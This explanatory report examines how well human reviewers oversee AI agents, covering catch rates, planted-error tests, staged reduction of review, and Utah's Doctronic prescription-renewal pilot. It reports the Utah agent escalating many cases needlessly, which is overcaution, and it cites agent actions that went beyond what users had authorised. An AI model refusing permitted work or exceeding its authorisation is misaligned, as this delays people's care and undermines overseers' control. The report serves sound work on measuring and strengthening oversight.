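Rare kinds of error may be the hardest to catch. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably notices wrong dates might still miss the one booking in 1,000 that is for the wrong customer.

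### Experiments on reviewing AI and agents

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

These experiments predate today's agents. Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose the reviewer of the 10,000 actions also wrongly rejects 3% of the 9,800 correct ones. She stops 140 errors but adds 294 needless rejections, so the combined accuracy is lower than the agent's alone. The organisation may still be better off if a needless rejection wastes five minutes and an error costs $200.

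In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's coding work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (a fault with no obvious symptom). Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how many defects they catch.

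The finished work may also not show everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, such as installing software or opening files. The effects of these actions may never appear in the code. Researchers know little about whether people who check the code carefully also check the actions carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approving actions, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

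An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, so adding their review would have made little difference. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's staff would. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the automated checker the default. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

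Reviewers' habits also change over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. The researchers' analysis of reviewers' comments pointed towards habituation as the reason for higher approval, although the agents having earned more trust could also explain it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

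### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement put the figure at 97%. Anthropic considers this a sign that many users approve by reflex. Its experiment supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone does not, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe.

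The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so people do push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, the share of reviewed actions that people reject or change, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. However, two very different pilots can have the same override rate. The example below assumes that reviewers reject only actions that are wrong.

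| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's errors | 200 | 1,400 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 70% | 10% |
| Actions rejected | 140 | 140 |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Errors missed | 60 | 1,260 |

Pilot A has a good agent and a fairly careful reviewer, while Pilot B has a poor agent and an inattentive reviewer. Pilot B lets through 21 times as many errors, but a manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the two apart.

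IMDA also recommends tracking response times, since quick decisions may signal fatigue or automation bias. But an expert can approve a simple case quickly and correctly, and a distracted reviewer can leave a case open for ten minutes. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm, which can identify one careless person but not a whole team that has stopped paying attention. These measures can show a manager where to investigate, but measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires cases with known errors.

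### Using planted errors to measure the catch rate

A team can add deliberate errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who detect it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard need more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026).

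Suppose each pilot's team plants 50 errors. The reviewer in Pilot A catches 35, or 70%. Because 50 is a small sample, the 95% interval (the range of catch rates reasonably consistent with this result) is wide, roughly 56% to 81%. The reviewer in Pilot B catches five, or 10% (interval roughly 4% to 21%). The two reviewers' catch rates clearly differ, even though their override rates are identical.

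The team can then estimate how many errors the agent made:

**agent's errors ≈ agent's errors caught ÷ catch rate**

For Pilot A, this gives 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 errors, of which the reviewer missed 60. For Pilot B, it gives 140 ÷ 0.1 = 1,400 errors, of which the reviewer missed 1,260. The team should leave planted errors out of the 140. These estimates are rough. If the true catch rate in Pilot A were 56%, the reviewer would have missed about 110 errors. If it were 81%, the reviewer would have missed about 33.

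The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. A team that plants only absurd errors, such as a $9 million refund, will overestimate the catch rate. It can make the test more realistic by copying mistakes the agent made during shadow running or customers reported later. The software must cancel every planted action, even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command existed only in the text of the prompt, so approving it did no damage.

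Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Reviewers should lose less trust if they know in advance that the queue contains test items and learn which items were tests after deciding on them.

Planted errors may also improve attention, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets reduced misses if they closely resembled the real ones. But their experiment added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. Adding 50 errors to 10,000 actions would raise the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to more detected cancers than having two people read each scan. A pilot should therefore use planted errors mainly to measure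 the catch rate.

### How well other remedies work

Some evidence supports shorter review queues. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, although even their early catch rate was poor. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up attention that a reviewer needs for dangerous ones, but it relies on modelling rather than a study of people. Making reviewers wait is less promising, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slower responses among the methods that failed to help people find rare targets.

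None of these studies tests asking reviewers for written reasons, which IMDA suggests for high-risk actions. Bainbridge's point about logs suggests that people could write "checked, looks fine" without checking. Asking for a specific fact from the original record, such as the date the warranty ends, would be better. Reviewers should also have to give a reason whether they approve or reject, since requiring one only for rejections would make approval easier.

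There is better evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, whereas explanations from the AI sometimes increased it. But reviewers then have to work through the whole case themselves, which removes most of the time the agent saves. A pilot could use this method for its highest-risk cases and a random sample of the rest.

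*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but it does not test either idea. Rotation could interrupt habits, but a reviewer who changes queues every hour may not know what has been happening in each one. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing before they took over.

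Doing some cases by hand helps preserve skills, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. The Government of Canada recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks for comparison, which can show whether the agent or the staff need retraining. This advice is based more on what is known about practice and memory than on trials with agents, but it takes little enough effort to be worthwhile in a small pilot. For example, the boiler company's clerks could book a few randomly chosen appointments each day without seeing the agent's proposals.

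An organisation could also hold approved actions for a few minutes so that reviewers can change their minds. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that this delay would catch some hasty clicks, but it would not help with errors the reviewer never noticed.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore fail to prevent harm, give governments a false sense of security, and help to legitimise flawed systems that officials might otherwise have rejected. They can also shift blame from the agencies and vendors responsible for a system to the employees who use it.

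Suppose a benefits office would never let an agent with a 14% error rate decide claims alone, but approves it because an officer will check every decision. If the officer catches only 10% of the errors, 126 of every 1,000 claimants still receive a wrong decision. The office is then using an agent it would otherwise have rejected, even though the review makes it only slightly safer for claimants.

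Defenders of human oversight can reply that this is an argument against untested oversight. Reviewers may do much better if they have enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to reject a decision, and planting errors can test this. Experts doing realistic work show weaker automation bias, which partly supports this reply, but the radiologists' results show that expertise alone is not enough. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of artificial tasks and conceptual arguments, so neither side has much evidence from ordinary workplaces.

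Green's proposal is fairly close to this reply. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it. The remaining disagreement is about how often organisations will meet that standard, since promising human review costs much less than testing and staffing it.

An organisation can set the required catch rate before a pilot starts. If the benefits office accepts no more than 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, an agent with a 14% error rate needs a reviewer who catches at least 120 of its 140 errors, or about 86%. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, falls short. The office would then have to improve the agent or the review, or keep the agent out of these decisions.

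## How much evidence is needed before human review is reduced?

An organisation needs enough checked cases to show that the agent's serious errors are rarer than the highest rate it could accept. If reviewers have found no serious errors, the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by that rate. A limit of 1% requires about 300 cases without a serious error, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Few pilots are large enough to justify removing review from work where even one serious error in 10,000 cases would be too many.

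### Four stages and a way back

Organisations usually reduce review in four stages, starting with shadow running. Next, a person approves every action. Then the agent acts alone and a person reviews every case soon afterwards. Finally, people review only a random sample.

The move from approval to later review is the largest step, because reviewers can then correct errors but no longer prevent them.

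The boiler company could set the following conditions for rescheduling appointments. A serious error here is one that makes a customer lose their warranty or leaves them without heating in winter.

| Stage | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | No serious error in 100 decisions | Not applicable |
| Approval of every booking | No serious error in the next 300, and the reviewer catches enough planted errors | The agent proposes two serious errors |
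| Review of every booking on the same day | No serious error in the next 600 | The agent makes one serious error |
| Random sample of 300 bookings a month | Not applicable | The agent makes one serious error, or the company changes the model, tools or customers |

The company should write these conditions down before the pilot starts. It also has to keep enough trained reviewers to go back to approving every booking at short notice.

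### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of making a serious error in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The equation therefore simplifies to *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

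| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 250 cases with no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent would make about 100 serious errors in 10,000 cases.

If reviewers find one error, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if they find two, to about 6.3. One serious error in 250 cases therefore gives an upper limit of about 1.9%.

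The boiler company can use the same method to decide when to stop reviewing simple date changes. Its agent seemed to get 1% of them wrong, and a review was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 2%. If the 1% came from one error in 100 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.7%, so reviews may still be worth their cost. With six errors in 600 checks, the upper limit falls just below 2%, and the company can stop reviewing these changes.

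These upper limits are too low if reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, 250 apparently clean cases give an upper limit of 1.2% ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7%. The limits are also too low if the cases resemble each other. For example, reading 250 invoices from one supplier correctly is weak evidence that an agent can read other suppliers' invoices.

For rare but expensive actions, collecting enough evidence can take decades. The company makes 50 supplier payments a month, so it would need 50 years to collect 30,000 of them. It should keep a person approving payments, or make each error less costly, instead of waiting for that evidence.

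### How many cases to sample

Once people review only a sample, they can miss a fault entirely. If 1% of cases are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including at least one error:

**1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%**

If an agent gets 1% of cases wrong, checking 100 random cases gives a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The number of cases checked matters far more than the percentage. A rule to "check 5%" means 50 checks a month if the agent handles 1,000 cases, but 500 if it handles 10,000.

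Small samples add up over time. If an agent makes errors in 1% of cases, a team that checks 50 of 1,000 cases each month would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error after six months, but by then the agent would have made about 60. The team can do better by checking more of the cases in which an error would do more harm, as long as it also checks a random sample of the rest.

### When old evidence stops counting

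The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the agent stays the same. A new model may avoid the old model's mistakes but make others that do not appear in the old record. A new tool adds actions that nobody has reviewed. New users bring different requests. For example, an agent that has rescheduled visits for 1,000 homeowners may fail when a landlord writes about 40 flats in one email.

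After such a change, the organisation should go back at least one stage. It can shorten the repeated stage by first running stored cases through the new version in a test environment. This shows whether the agent still handles the old cases, but not whether it can handle new ones. The contract should require the vendor to announce model updates in advance, so that the organisation knows when to repeat a stage.

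Even an unchanged agent can give different answers to the same case, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 90% of cases and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every case. A team could find the kinds of cases the first agent fails on and send them to a person. The second agent could fail today on a case it handled correctly yesterday, and if it ran every case three times, it would succeed all three times on only about 73% of them.

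Test scores can hide this difference. In the HiL-Bench results described earlier, an agent got credit for a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts, whereas a customer usually gets one. A team can repeat each test case several times in a sandbox and count the cases in which every attempt succeeds. Running 25 bookings ten times each shows how consistent the agent is on those 25, but a team would learn much more from 250 different bookings. Consistent results can also be wrong, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

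### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah has applied staged review to medicine. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an agent from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules to let companies test AI products. Federal and state laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

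The terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine.
2. The agent checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions, for a more recent prescription.
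3. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
4. The agent recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician.

The agent must escalate if it finds conflicting information, such as a different dose in Surescripts, or if the case is complex or outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

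The agent is not allowed to start a new treatment or change an existing one. The agreed list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. It includes vitamins and allergy tablets, but also antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners.

Physicians' review shrinks in three phases. The last column applies the rule of three to a perfect record with no change to the agent.

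| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24% for both phases together |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number checked |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase two, in which Doctronic samples only 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker test. If the company checked only 100 of the 1,000 patients, finding no errors in either phase would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.9%, not 0.24%.

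The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two starts, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Without a number, an outsider can't tell what result would be good enough or what would send the pilot back a phase.

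### 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

Reports differ on how many cases physicians review in phase one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. Stanford Law School's summary of *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum article, also gives 250 patients.

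The agreement is the better authority, so the minimum is 250 patients in total, unless the state has since approved a stricter rule in writing. Requiring 250 prescriptions per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews, because the drug list uses at least nine classes.

With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, each drug would have little more than one patient on average. Common blood-pressure tablets would have more, and some drugs would have none. A clean record would therefore be some evidence of how the agent handles typical renewals, but almost none of how it handles any single unusual drug. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that some patients renew two or three prescriptions in quick succession. These renewals add to the total but are not independent, because the agent relies on the same patient's account of their health each time.

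Phase one has lasted longer than the figure of 250 might suggest. The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a physician still had to approve every recommendation in October 2026, nine months after the announcement. HealthDay's November report on Utah's AI pilots, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), mentions no move to phase two. The agreement covers 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

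### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agent escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all requests that fell into each of four outcomes.

| | Physician agreed with the agent | Physician disagreed |
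|---|---|---|
| **Agent recommended renewal** | 65.5%: renewal appropriate | 6.5%: physician wanted more information |
| **Agent escalated** | 19.3%: caution appropriate | 8.7%: agent too cautious |

The 6.5% of renewals matter most for safety because, in phases two and three, the agent would send them to a pharmacy before any physician could ask for more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the example of a physician who wants a laboratory result to confirm that a renewal is appropriate.

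The 91% also overstates how well the agent spotted problem cases. Physicians thought 25.8% of all requests called for caution. The agent escalated 19.3% and would have renewed the other 6.5%, so it caught about three quarters of these cases.

Doctronic had a second physician review the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the agent's recommendations to renew, so both wanted more information in about 3% of them, or 2.2% of all requests. If those are the only true misses, the agent identified about 90% of the cases that needed caution.

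Doctors disagree with each other, so some of the 6.5% is probably ordinary variation. Utah officials claim in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with each other. But published accounts describe a second opinion only when the first physician disagreed with the agent, a procedure that can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. A fairer test would also send a second physician a random sample of the renewals where the first physician agreed with the agent, since the second might object to some.

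The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the agent does well. They judged each renewal using information the agent had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent diagnosis, the physician might not have known about it either and would have agreed with the agent's mistake. Reviewers who see an agent's recommendation first also tend to accept it. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address the conflict of interest but will find missing facts only if the evaluators can see patients' full records.

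News accounts of the results give percentages without the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If 91% meant 91 of 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. With 910 of 1,000, it would run from about 89% to 93%. The state should publish the counts, because nobody can apply the rule of three without them.

After about three months, the state reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that people could exploit by deliberately misusing the agent, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also acknowledged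 that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The absence of reported incidents is reassuring but weak evidence. Physicians approved every renewal during this period, so the record reflects their work as well as the agent's. Patients who become ill weeks after a renewal may also not connect the two.

### Tuning the agent changes what the results apply to

The agent was too cautious in 8.7% of requests, which took up patients' time and made more work for physicians but did not result in any wrong prescriptions. TechTarget reports that the state, in its data sheet, welcomes this caution in a new system and says officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals.

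Tuning the agent to escalate fewer cases would undermine some of the evidence. The 91% agreement rate applies to the cases the agent approved at its old setting. The newly approved cases would be ones it used to escalate, and physicians agreed with almost 70% of those escalations. After any tuning, Doctronic should restart the count of 250 patients, or at least have physicians approve every case the old version would have escalated.

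Doctronic's original evidence has a similar weakness. The company supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

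### Objections from physicians and consumer advocates

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also said that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

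Utah Department of Commerce officials refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They invited the board to review the data, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

The reply addresses the charge that patients were in danger in April, but not the board's wider objection. Phase one is safe largely because physicians do the work that they would stop doing in the later phases. The pilot is supposed to show whether the agent can do that work alone, but the state had no numerical standard for deciding this.

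Two other organisations joined the criticism. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote that renewal is not an administrative task that can "safely be treated as low risk for automation". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's agent asks about side effects, but it can't detect a rash that the patient doesn't mention. Pavelle points out that the agent checks for drug interactions at every renewal, which a busy clinic may not do.

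Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised legal concerns in her JAMA Health Forum article. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the agent's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an approved system without the scrutiny the original received.

State officials partly accepted the point about responsibility. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) noted that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's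 improvements. They also list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

Doctronic's plans support the concern about scope, since Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the company has shown the system to be safe. Utah has since approved other medical pilots, including a second refill agent, from August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar design, in which licensed prescribers at first review refills before they are issued, and in later phases only afterwards.

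Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. According to HealthDay, Nolla Health met the licensing board before its agent began prescribing acne treatments in October 2026, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

Nolla's agent writes new prescriptions rather than renewing old ones, but it can choose only among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. One hundred cases without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, but they would include an average of more than 12 patients per drug, compared with Doctronic's one or two. Nolla's smaller trial could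 therefore provide better evidence about each drug, and its errors should do less harm.

### What the agent can't see in a pharmacy record

Several of these objections are about missing information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient received, but not necessarily their latest kidney tests, a new diagnosis or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its 6 May memorandum that incomplete information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

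The office considered three options:

- **Required records:** the agent could renew a prescription only if it had the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- **Encouraged records:** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and record why a patient declined.
- **No change:** the pilot would continue without either.

It chose encouragement because a strict rule would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Clinicians approve refills from long queues with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of some drugs without a prescriber's approval.

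These comparisons are fair, but the office itself conceded that they have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, whereas the agent could renew a prescription repeatedly. The office also justified the weaker rule partly by the physicians' review in phase one. That review is due to shrink in the later phases, so the state should reconsider the rule before phase two.

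The memorandum is also inconsistent about the drug list. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. It proposes a similar test for the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. If those tests are necessary, the original list did not fully exclude drugs that need monitoring.

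The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and sending patients on blood thinners to a physician if they report any sign of bleeding. According to the State of Utah slides, one drug has been removed, but HealthDay reports two.

### Is a routine task in medicine low-risk?

In its application, Doctronic described a routine refill as a "lower risk patient encounter" that deserved less regulatory scrutiny. Public Citizen rejects that description, and both can find support in the drug list. A routine task, in which most cases follow the same pattern, is low-risk only if the exceptions cause little harm.

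An unnecessary renewal might waste a few dollars if the drug is an allergy tablet, but could contribute to a fatal bleed if it is a blood thinner. Both requests look the same to a clerk, and a patient may renew either drug for years without trouble. The exclusion criteria described earlier would rule out the blood thinner because its worst outcome is irreversible.

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. But people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which a faster renewal may not change. The agent could be credited with preventing deaths only if the pilot showed that its renewals led patients to take their medicine more regularly.

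Prescription renewal is therefore too broad a category to call low-risk. A more cautious first pilot would have covered a few dozen drugs for which a mistaken renewal does little harm, and counted reviewed cases separately for each drug class. Physicians could have kept approving every renewal of the riskier drugs while the agent prepared the information.

Even then, an error rate of 1% or 3% would be hard to interpret without a comparable rate for ordinary clinics. According to Utah's memorandum, precise national data on how carefully clinicians review ordinary renewals are limited. Utah now knows mainly how often Doctronic's own physicians agree with its agent. The state could ask independent physicians with access to full health records to judge a random mix of renewals from Doctronic and ordinary clinics, without telling them which is which. If the agent made serious errors no more often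 than the clinics did, Utah would have a reason to reduce review for that class of drugs.
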